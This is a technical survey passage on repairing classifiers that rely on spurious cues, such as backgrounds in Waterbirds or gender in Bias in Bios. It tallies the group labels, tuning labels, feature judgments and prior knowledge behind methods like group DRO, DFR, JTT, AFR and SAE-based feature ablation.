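# Counting human supervision when spurious correlations are repaired by inspecting features or by labelling groups

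## Spurious cues and the kinds of human input a repair can use

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. Training on labelled examples strengthens its use of whatever properties predict the label in those examples. A spurious cue is one of these properties that the developers do not want the classifier to use.

Medical imaging has well-known examples of spurious cues. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens specific to one hospital's scans. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier that learns to detect the drain scores well on that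 dataset but does worse on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

Researchers can repair such a classifier in two broad ways. They can collect examples annotated with the cue and use them to retrain or reweight the model, or a person can inspect the model's internal features and switch off those that look irrelevant to the task. Proponents often present the second way as needing less supervision, because nobody annotates the cue. Checking that claim requires counting everything people contribute to each repair, including contributions that papers do not usually list as supervision.

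### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that much later work uses as its test case. They cut birds out of photographs from one collection, using its pixel masks, and pasted them onto scenes from another. Oceans and lakes served as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. The target is the type of bird, and the spurious cue is the background. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background.

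A group is the set of examples that share both a class and a value of the cue, so Waterbirds has four. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the training counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers with bird types and backgrounds both swapped, giving 3,498 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues themselves describe the 56 as waterbirds on land.) The groups of 184 and 56 images are the minority groups, in which the cue points to the wrong class. A group label identifies which of the four groups an image belongs to. The bird type is already known for training images, so adding a group label only requires labelling the background.

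Average accuracy can look healthy while a classifier fails almost completely on a minority group. The following numbers are invented. Two classifiers each get 950 of 1,000 test images right:

| Group | Images | Classifier A, correct | Classifier B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 728 | 694 |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 3 | 38 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 218 | 209 |
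| Average accuracy | | 95% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 7.5% | 90% |

Classifier A relies almost entirely on the background. We can detect this by measuring worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Real models come close to these figures. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network for a single pass over the data, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. With strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly, it reached 95.7% and 21.3%.

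The measure is noisy when a group is small. With ten waterbirds on land, one photograph changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced the backgrounds in their validation and test sets, with half of each type of bird on land and half on water. When they reported average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and ablation

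A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird every time. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they put the same test birds on plain grey. The network already contained the information about birds, but its last step gave too much weight to the background. This was probably due partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a harder synthetic task without such pretraining, where a simple digit perfectly predicted whether the photograph below it showed a car or a truck, they could not recover the vehicle type with high accuracy.

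Findings like the one on grey backgrounds are what make it plausible to repair a model by editing its features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose activity a person can inspect and change. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

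x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the vector of activations at one place in the model for one input. Each vᵢ is a fixed unit vector, fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i on that input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε(x) plus a penalty on feature activity, and the penalty drives most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. For a small language model, Marks and colleagues used autoencoders with 64 times as many features as x has entries.

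Ablation sets a feature's activity to zero, or to its average over some dataset, so that its variation no longer affects the output. Suppose only two features are active on a photograph, open water at strength 3 and webbed feet at strength 2. Then x = 3v₁ + 2v₂ + b + ε. Zero-ablating the water feature leaves 2v₂ + b + ε. If the feature's average activity is 1.2, mean-ablating it gives 1.2v₁ + 2v₂ + b + ε, and the v₁ term is the same for every photograph. In SHIFT, a repair that Marks and colleagues built on ablation, a person reads through the features a classifier depends on and ablates the irrelevant ones.

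Any trace of the cue in the error term ε(x) stays in the model however many features a person switches off. This term accounted for 1–15% of the variance of x in Marks and colleagues' autoencoders.

### Why the training data cannot identify the cue

Suppose that every training waterbird appears on water and every training landbird on land. Write X₁ for the bird (1 for a waterbird), X₂ for the background (1 for water) and Y for the label. In every training image, all three equal 1 or all three equal 0, so the rules "answer X₁" and "answer X₂" both make no mistakes. More training images or a held-out set from the same source will not separate the rules, because they give the same answer on every such image. They differ on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the training set contains neither. Training will still produce one rule or some mixture, usually favouring what is easiest to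 learn, but the result is not evidence of what the developers wanted.

One might hope that a few exceptions would settle the matter. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that in general they do not. Their example mixes data from two environments, sources in which the cue is reliable to different degrees, and keeps no record of which example came from where. The mixture has these probabilities:

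| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ both equal Y | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ equals Y | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ equals Y | 0.2125 |
| Neither equals Y | 0.0375 |

Two different processes generate exactly this table. In the first, X₁ is the stable property and equals Y with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ is the cue and equals Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average. The first row is then 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, the second is 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, and so on. In the second process, X₂ is the stable property and equals Y with probability 0.85 in both environments, while X₁ equals Y with probability 0.8 in one and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average. The products are the same. An algorithm that receives only X₁, X₂ and Y therefore gets the same data from both processes, and any rule it learns will fail to generalise in at least one of them.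 Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for data of this kind, there is always another process with the same distribution but a different set of properties to rely on.

The experiment used coloured handwritten digits. In one version, the digit's shape is the stable property and its colour is the cue, and in the other these roles are swapped. At test time, the cue mostly reverses, agreeing with the label one time in ten.

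| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The first three methods had only inputs and labels, and each did badly on one of the two versions. Environment inference assumes, roughly, that the spurious cue is whatever a normally trained model relies on most. This is true when shape is the intended property, but when colour is, the method discards the property it should keep. The fourth method did well on both versions because it was also given the environment each example came from.

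Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, cites this result as the reason that no procedure can, in general, identify a shortcut without side information. That information can come from a person during the repair, from an assumption somebody built into the algorithm, or from a record of where the data came from. People supplied it in every case, so a comparison that leaves out the last two will make some methods look less supervised than they are. Marks and colleagues put the underlying point in terms of intention, arguing that an unintended signal is wrong because nobody intended it, even if it predicts the label perfectly well.

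### A short fact that labels convey slowly

For Waterbirds, the missing information can be stated in three words, "ignore the background", but conveying it through group labels can take much more work. Only 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds are on land. An annotator who wants 50 of them for retraining, and looks through the waterbirds in random order, would have to check roughly a thousand images. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no waterbirds on land to find.

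Roder and Schweighofer deleted both minority groups from the training set and reran the standard methods. Every remaining waterbird had the label "water", so the group labels only repeated the class labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% with plain training. It fell to 27.6% with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, and to 15.1% with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on data balanced across groups.

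The same authors then supplied the fact in another form, by having people mark which patches of 287 images, about 5% of the training set, showed the bird. A small network learned from those marks to separate birds from scenery, and the authors used it to paste birds onto other backgrounds throughout the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher than with the next-best method, which had reached 79.1% using a mask for every training image. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also started from cut-out objects on random backgrounds, and passed 90% with no minority examples in training or validation. They report near-peak robustness from as few as 50 segmented objects. Their synthetic images for this test drew on the same two collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds. This may inflate the Waterbirds figure, though they also report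 gains on real photographs.

Both methods need little human input because their designers knew where the cue was. Swapping backgrounds would not remove the drain from the chest X-rays, since the drain lies inside the patient and is therefore part of the foreground.

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, does not build in the location of the spurious cue. Suppose the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. A model can fit the labels by using either the animal or the ground, and labelling one image of a cow in the desert shows which rule is right. DivDis trains one network with two outputs that both fit the training labels but make statistically independent predictions on a pool of unlabelled images. It then uses labels for the images where the outputs disagree most to choose the better output. On Waterbirds with perfect correlation, DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with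 four such labels than either of two fine-tuning methods had with 128. One label was enough on a simpler synthetic task. Lee and colleagues also note that a person could choose between the outputs without new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each one uses.

However, DivDis needs a pool of unlabelled images in which the correlation is broken. For Waterbirds, this pool was the benchmark's validation images, which Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately balanced. In a hospital, someone would first have to gather scans of untreated patients.

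### The inputs to count

These cases include most of the ways people put information into a repair. Seven kinds of input cover the rest of the literature well enough, and a fair account of any method reports how much of each kind the method uses, even when the amount is zero.

| Kind of input | What people contribute | Example from Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | The target class of an example | "Waterbird" |
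| Group labels for fitting | The cue, on examples used to set the model's weights | "Land", on images used to retrain the last layer |
| Group labels for tuning | The cue, on validation data: held-out examples used to choose settings, stopping times or the final model | "Land", on images that decide when training stops |
| Feature judgments | One decision per feature on whether it is relevant to the task | "Responds to waves, so irrelevant" |
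| Labelled examples for interpreting or choosing features | Labels that help show what a feature responds to, or which features to ablate | Twenty images marked land or water, used to rank features |
| Prior knowledge of the cue | What the researcher knew or suspected beforehand | "It is probably the background" |
| One-off assets | Work or computing done once and reusable across repairs | Bird masks, a trained SAE |

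Every method here starts from the same labelled training set, so class labels differ between methods only when a method asks for new ones. The label on the cow in the desert is an ordinary class label, but it serves the same purpose as a group label because the cue and the target disagree on that image. Marks and colleagues call labelled examples disambiguating data when the cue predicts the label less well than the intended property does. New labels on such examples should be counted, whether the annotator recorded a class or a group.

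Group labels get two rows because a method can avoid them in fitting and still depend on them in tuning. Papers that describe a method as free of group labels sometimes mean only that it does not use them in fitting. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on four benchmarks, choosing the final model either with or without group labels on the validation set. Without them, worst-group accuracy averaged over the benchmarks was 10.4 to 24.4 points lower, depending on the method. The drop was 15.6 points for plain training, which does not use group labels in fitting.

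A repair can also use labels to choose features, which changes no weights and is easy to overlook. If a researcher marks twenty images as land or water and ablates the features that track the difference, the repair has used twenty labels of the cue.

Prior knowledge is the hardest input to quantify, and it comes before several of the others. A researcher has to suspect that backgrounds matter before anyone can label them. Sagawa and colleagues describe defining their groups from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. Even rough knowledge can help a lot. In a supplementary experiment on celebrity faces, where the target was hair colour and the cue was sex, they withheld the label for sex and gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, along with four distractors such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute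 and 37.8% for plain training. It is reasonable to record prior knowledge in words, by stating whether the researcher had no suspicion, a list of candidates, or the name of the cue.

One-off assets need an entry because they can contain labour and knowledge that might otherwise go uncounted. Marks and colleagues describe training SAEs as a large upfront effort, made once per model. Most of that effort is computing. Other assets contain information about the cue itself. Alavi's method, PEEL, trains on images edited to change a suspected cue while keeping the label the same. A validator screens the edits, and an audit checks a sample of those it accepts. Alavi gave PEEL a reusable library containing the benchmarks' own editing operators, written by somebody who knew the cues. With this library, PEEL beat the group-label methods on Waterbirds and on a similar dataset of cars. With edits generated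 from scratch, it did better than plain training on five of six benchmarks but worse than with exact edits.

The rows are in different units, and adding them up takes a conversion into hours or money.

### Labels used only to measure the repair

The table leaves out group labels used only to evaluate a repair. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test set, whatever the repair was. Marks and colleagues, for instance, removed a classifier's dependence on gender without using gender labels, then used a gender-labelled set to show that they had. Those labels should not be counted as part of the repair's supervision, because the repaired model would be the same without them and any competing method would need the same set to produce a comparable number.

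The separation holds only if the test results don't influence any choices about the repair. Suppose a researcher ablates 20 features, checks worst-group accuracy on the test set, then tries ablating 40 and keeps the better version. The researcher has used the test labels for tuning, so those labels belong in the tuning row.

Measuring accuracy on a minority group also takes many examples. An accuracy of 90% estimated from 56 images has a standard error of four percentage points, and reducing that to a little over one takes about 600 images. Sagawa and colleagues could supply as many waterbirds on land as they liked because they composed the images themselves, but they note that they could not do this for their other datasets. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept the correlation strong in the validation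 data as well, as it would be for a practitioner with scarce medical images, and concluded that too few minority examples remained for reliable tuning. The same scarcity affects anyone who repairs a model by inspecting features and then wants to know whether the repair worked.

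## Group-label methods: labels used for training and labels used for tuning

Plain training minimises the average loss over all examples, and 56 waterbirds on land contribute little to an average over 4,795 images. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, write its objective as

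L(θ) = max over groups g of (1/N_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, N_g is the number of training examples in group g, the sum runs over those examples, and ℓ is the loss on one of them. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight w_g and raises the weights of groups with high loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use this update in their own method:

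w_g ← w_g · exp(η L_g), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1

L_g is the group's average loss and η is a step size. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25 each, and the loss is 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups. With η = 1, large enough to make the effect easy to see, one update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.57 and lowers the others to 0.14 each. The network then trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. Computing those losses requires a group label on every training example.

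### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, needs group labels only on a smaller held-out set. The first stage is plain training with class labels. The second stage freezes the network, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a set B with equal numbers from each group. Writing h(x) for the frozen network's output, a list of 2,048 numbers per image, the second stage minimises

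(1/|B|) Σ ℓ(φ·h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖φ‖₁

over the new last-layer weights φ. The penalty λ‖φ‖₁ is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many of them to zero. To form B, Kirichenko and colleagues kept every validation example from the smallest group and drew equally many from each other group. They did this ten times and averaged the resulting weights.

Their second image benchmark was CelebA, the celebrity faces mentioned earlier, with blond hair as the target and sex as the cue. The label counts below are sums of the group sizes listed for each dataset in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The accuracies come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

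| Method | Group labels, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Group labels, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0 | 74.9% | 0 | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 5,994 | 91.4% | 182,637 | 88.9% |
| DFR | 1,199 | 92.9% | 19,867 | 88.3% |

DFR did about as well as group DRO with a fifth of the labels on Waterbirds and a ninth on CelebA. Both methods lowered average accuracy. DFR lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

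Group DRO's label count includes the validation set because people choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on that set. DFR uses the same validation labels for both fitting and tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues first fitted the last layer on half of the validation set and chose the penalty strength, λ, on the other half, then refitted on the whole set. Without the penalty, DFR reached 87.7% on Waterbirds, so about 5 of the 18 points it gained depend on a setting chosen using group labels.

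DFR also benefits from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which only has to be done once. When the network started from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but still 85.0% on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images of its own.

### Why retraining one layer is enough

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score their network gave a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the scores it gave the bird alone and the background alone. Retraining only the last layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution without the network having to relearn what a waterbird looks like. There were too few balanced validation images to train the whole network. When the team trained all the layers from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

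DFR works better when the retraining examples are new to the network. It reached 80.7% on CelebA when retrained on a balanced subset of the training images. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the blond men from the first stage and used them only in the second, the figure rose to 89.0%. This is probably because a network that has already fitted its few minority examples gets them right whatever features it uses, so those examples no longer help identify which features generalise. LaBonte and colleagues found a similar effect on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Retraining the last layer on comments the network had already seen gave 61.9%, close to the 60.2% it started from, while retraining on held-out comments gave 77.9%.

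The held-out comments were as unbalanced across groups as the training set, and LaBonte and colleagues left open why retraining on them works so well.

### How many labels it takes to find a minority group

Building a small balanced set can require many labels. If a fraction q of examples belongs to a group, an annotator who labels examples in random order needs about m/q labels on average to find m members. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.17% of the Waterbirds training set, so finding one takes about 86 labels, and finding 50 takes about 4,300.

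Knowing the classes in advance saves most of this work. Among waterbirds alone, q is 5.0%, which gives the roughly one thousand labels mentioned earlier. Finding 50 landbirds on water takes another thousand, because 184 of the 3,682 landbirds are on water. The annotator finds the majority-group images during the same search. A balanced set of 200 images therefore takes about 2,000 background labels, and counting only the 200 leaves out nine-tenths of them.

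On Waterbirds, DFR avoids most of this search because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. Its two smallest groups have 133 images each, out of 1,199. At the training set's proportions, even an annotator who went through one class at a time would need about 5,300 labels to find 133 waterbirds on land and 133 landbirds on water.

CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way. Only 182 of its 19,867 faces are blond men, so each of DFR's balanced sets contains 728 faces, 182 from each of the four groups. The method didn't need sex labels for all 19,867 faces. Labelling the sex of the 3,056 blond people and about 370 others could have produced a balanced set of the same size.

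The retraining set does not have to be fully balanced either. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on 368 CelebA faces and varied how many were blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men (an equal share) and 78.2% with 23, compared with 44.1% for plain training. If an annotator looks only at blond people, finding 92 men takes about 1,540 labels and finding 23 takes about 390. The first 390 labels therefore give roughly three-quarters of the gain here.

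### Methods that drop group labels from training

Several methods try to find the minority examples from the behaviour of a trained model. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, uses the model's mistakes. It trains a network for T passes over the data, collects the set E of training examples that the network misclassifies, and trains a second network with

L = (λ/|E|) Σ ℓ over E + (1/|Eᶜ|) Σ ℓ over Eᶜ

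where Eᶜ contains the remaining examples and λ sets how much the mistakes count. A network that relies on the background will get many waterbirds on land wrong, so E should be rich in them. But this depends on T. As Qiu and colleagues point out, E approaches the whole training set if the first network trains too briefly and approaches the empty set if it trains too long. JTT's users choose T by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. The losses that Idrissi and colleagues measured when they selected models without group labels give some idea of how much such choices can matter.

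Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and colleagues, avoids the problem of stopping at the right moment. It trains a network normally on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, where the network still makes mistakes. Example i gets the weight

μᵢ ∝ β · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, β corrects for the size of the class, and γ sets how strongly poor predictions count. With γ = 4.4, an image with p̂ = 0.1 counts 48 times as much as an image of the same class with p̂ = 0.98. At that value, the four Waterbirds groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is not far from equal shares.

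Qiu and colleagues chose γ, a second penalty and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then reduced the number of validation labels. With five labels on Waterbirds, AFR kept nearly its full gain. With the same five, DFR did worse than plain training because it fitted its weights to them. Five images, with one or two at most in each group, are too few to rank settings usefully, so the result is better read as evidence that AFR's settings matter little on Waterbirds. With the second penalty switched off, every value of γ they tried between 0 and 30 beat plain training by a wide margin.

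On CelebA, tuning AFR cannot balance the groups. Blond men are the worst group, but the next-worst group is 14 times larger and receives most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weighting that best balanced the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance them either. When they used the true groups to set balanced weights, accuracy reached 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR, so the group labels add information here that is missing from the model's mistakes.

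LaBonte and colleagues introduced SELF, or selective last-layer finetuning. Its best version compares the fully trained network with a copy saved early in training, picks the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and finetunes the last layer on those. It needs class labels only for the 20 to 500 examples it picks. Selecting by disagreement also works when the early copy relies less on the spurious cue than the final network does. This happens on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, contrary to what JTT assumes.

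The results table in LaBonte and colleagues lists SELF as using no group annotations, but according to the caption, group labels were used to select the model. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels for half of the validation set, about 600 images on Waterbirds and 9,900 on CelebA, to choose the number of examples, the learning rate and the early copy. They report that SELF still performs well with 1% of these labels, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, of which about one would be a blond man. As with AFR, so few labels can hardly have guided the choice, so most of the settings in the search must have worked reasonably well.

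Kirichenko and colleagues observed in 2022 that nearly all methods in the field used group-labelled data for tuning, including those that did not train on it. They argued that anyone who has such data should also fit the model to it.

### Choosing settings without group labels

LaBonte and colleagues also tested a version of last-layer retraining that uses no group labels at any stage. It balances the held-out examples by class and keeps every setting fixed. They took the settings from earlier work, much of which had tuned on group labels, so a little group information may have entered through them. The method reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, as good as DFR, with half of the validation set as held-out data.

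Most of that success comes from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. When LaBonte and colleagues held out 5% of the training images instead, the method scored 72.4%, no better than class-balanced training at 72.6%. Adding half of the validation images to plain training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 81.6% on Waterbirds, but only from 44.1% to 44.5% on CelebA. A method that trains on Waterbirds validation images therefore learns something about the cue even if it never uses a group label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) make this point about the benchmark in *Out of Spuriousity* and note that building such a validation set itself requires annotations.

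On datasets other than Waterbirds, the version that holds out 5% of the training set more fairly shows what is possible with no group information. It raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious cue is a negation word.

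PRUSC, by Le and colleagues, looks for the cue in the network's internal representation. They found that a network trained in the ordinary way groups CelebA faces by attributes such as sex and beards, even among faces with the same hair colour. PRUSC sorts the training examples into eight clusters by their last hidden layer and draws a class-balanced sample spread across the clusters. It then switches off about half of the network's weights, chosen to bring examples of the same class closer together across clusters and move examples in the same cluster apart. Finally, it briefly trains the network in the ordinary way on the same sample.

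Le and colleagues state that PRUSC needs no group labels for training or tuning, but its worst-group accuracy depends on its settings. On CelebA, this accuracy was low and unstable with fewer than eight clusters, and it was highest when PRUSC removed 40% to 50% of the weights. The main results use settings close to the ones that worked best, and measuring either effect requires group labels.

EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling) replaces the tuning labels with inferred ones. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, split the validation set into two parts. They refit the last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class in the first part. They use the plain model's predictions to divide the second part into two environments in which the model's output relates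 differently to the label. They then choose the k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst-performing combination of environment and class.

The table compares these methods. The third column matters mainly for Waterbirds, because of its balanced validation set.

| Method | Group labels used for tuning | Images used to repair the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation set | Training | 86.7% | 81.1% |
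| AFR | Validation set | Training | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| SELF | Half of validation set | Validation | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| EVaLS, tuned on true groups | Part of validation set | Validation | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| EVaLS | None | Validation | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Class-balanced retraining | None | Validation | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| PRUSC | None | Training | 82.5% | 89.7% |

The two EVaLS rows give the cleanest measure of the tuning labels' effect, because nothing else changed. Removing the labels lowered the score by 1.0 point on Waterbirds and by 1.4 on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two cues, and raised it by 0.7 on CelebA. All three differences are within the variation between training runs. They are far smaller than the drop Idrissi and colleagues found when they removed group labels without replacing them.

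EVaLS replaces group labels with the assumption that whatever cue the plain model relies on is suspect. This is much like the environment inference method that discarded colour when colour was the intended property. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept Lin and colleagues' impossibility result and say they do not try to identify the cue from data alone. They aim to make a model robust against what it has already learned to rely on.

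The assumption also limits where the method applies. Across the datasets with spurious correlations, a minority group's share of its class differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the inferred environments. For the minority class of CivilComments, the difference was 0.8 points, so the environments provided almost no information about the groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat CivilComments and MultiNLI as outside the method's scope. A user would need some idea of the kind of cue involved to know whether a new dataset was also out of scope.

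### How precisely a few minority examples can rank models

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, an estimate from n randomly chosen members of the group has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true accuracy of 90%, this gives the following errors on the groups that usually decide the score:

| Group | Examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, half of validation set | 66 | 3.7 points |
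| Blond men, half of CelebA validation set | 91 | 3.1 points |
| Waterbirds on land, whole validation set | 133 | 2.6 points |
| Blond men, CelebA test set | 180 | 2.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land, Waterbirds test set | 642 | 1.2 points |

Tuning compares many such estimates and keeps the highest. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land, and a researcher measures each on 66 images. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be nearly 96% on average. Real settings are measured on the same validation images, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller. The final test score is still unbiased if the test images are separate, but the labels may have barely helped the researcher choose between the settings.

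Taking the worst of several groups introduces an error in the opposite direction. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 90% and each estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, the lower estimate will average about 88.5%.

Estimating accuracy precisely takes many labels when the group is rare. An estimate with standard error s takes about p(1 − p)/(q s²) labels, where p is the accuracy on the group and q is the group's share of the examples checked. At 90% accuracy, a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 waterbirds on land. At the training set's proportions, finding them means checking the backgrounds of about 18,000 waterbirds, sixteen times as many as the training set contains.

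The same error affects published rankings. DFR, group DRO and PRUSC have test scores of 88.3%, 88.9% and 89.7% on CelebA. If blond men are the worst group in each case, the whole range corresponds to two or three photographs out of 180. Comparing two models on the same photographs removes some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the hard ones, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence of a real difference. The ± figures in these papers usually describe variation between training runs on a fixed test set, so they leave this error out.

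### Where group-label methods stood at the end of 2025

Most of the results above date from 2021 to 2024, and the best scores on the two image benchmarks have changed little since. SCER, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues, reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with the 92.9% and 88.3% reported for DFR in 2022.

SCER keeps group DRO's weighted loss and adds two terms based on each group's average internal representation. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a direction for the cue. The difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a direction for the intended property. One term penalises last-layer weights that line up with the cue direction, and the other rewards weights that line up with the direction for the intended property.

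Park and colleagues motivate this with a simplified model in which each group's representations have a normal distribution of the same shape and the minority groups are almost absent from training. The worst-group error is then Φ((s − c)/2), where s and c measure how strongly the classifier relies on the cue and on the intended property, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1 and c = 3, the error is 16%, and it falls to 7% if s is lowered to zero. SCER needs as many training labels as group DRO because it computes an average for every group.

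SCER's advantage over group DRO is clearer when minority examples are very rare. SCER reached 56.0% on coloured digits with a 99% correlation between colour and label, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. The two were within a point of each other when the correlation was 80%. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%.

Park and colleagues also ran SCER on inferred environments instead of true group labels. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO on the same environments, though both figures varied by more than five points between runs. The inferred environments matched the true groups more than 95% of the time on this dataset, a much higher rate than on CivilComments.

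Scores for the same method also differ widely between papers. For Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 91.4%, Le and colleagues report 87.0%, and Park and colleagues report 78.6%, a figure they took from an earlier benchmark study. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods, so comparing label budgets requires running the methods under the same conditions.

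More group labels do not help with a cue that nobody has identified. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with an object in the top half and a coloured digit or item of clothing in the bottom half. The bottom picture's colour and kind were both cues, but the group labels recorded only the kind. When colour agreed with the class 95% of the time, DFR with these labels scored about 35 points below DFR with labels for both cues. EVaLS did better than both DFR with the incomplete labels and a version of EVaLS tuned on those labels.

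## Inspecting 67 features to remove gender from a profession classifier

The methods in the previous section only work if some minority examples exist. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT, which ablates features a person judges irrelevant, for training data that has none. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a public dataset of short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier has to identify the profession from the text, and gender is the spurious cue.

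Marks and colleagues drew two sets from the dataset. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained the classifier on the ambiguous set, where group labels would only repeat the class labels, and used the balanced set to test whether it had learned to predict profession or gender.

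The classifier uses Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through the model, averaged the activations at its second-to-last layer over all the words, and fitted a linear classifier to the averages, leaving the language model unchanged. On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

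These two numbers also show how the classifier did on the groups missing from training. Write s for its average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c for its average accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second pair, every wrong answer about profession matches the person's gender. With four equal groups, profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G are therefore

P = (s + c)/2 and G = (s + 1 − c)/2

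which gives s = P + G − 0.5 and c = P − G + 0.5. For this classifier, s is 99.3% and c is 24.5%. It was almost always right on the kinds of people it had trained on and wrong about three-quarters of the time on the others.

### Scoring half a million features

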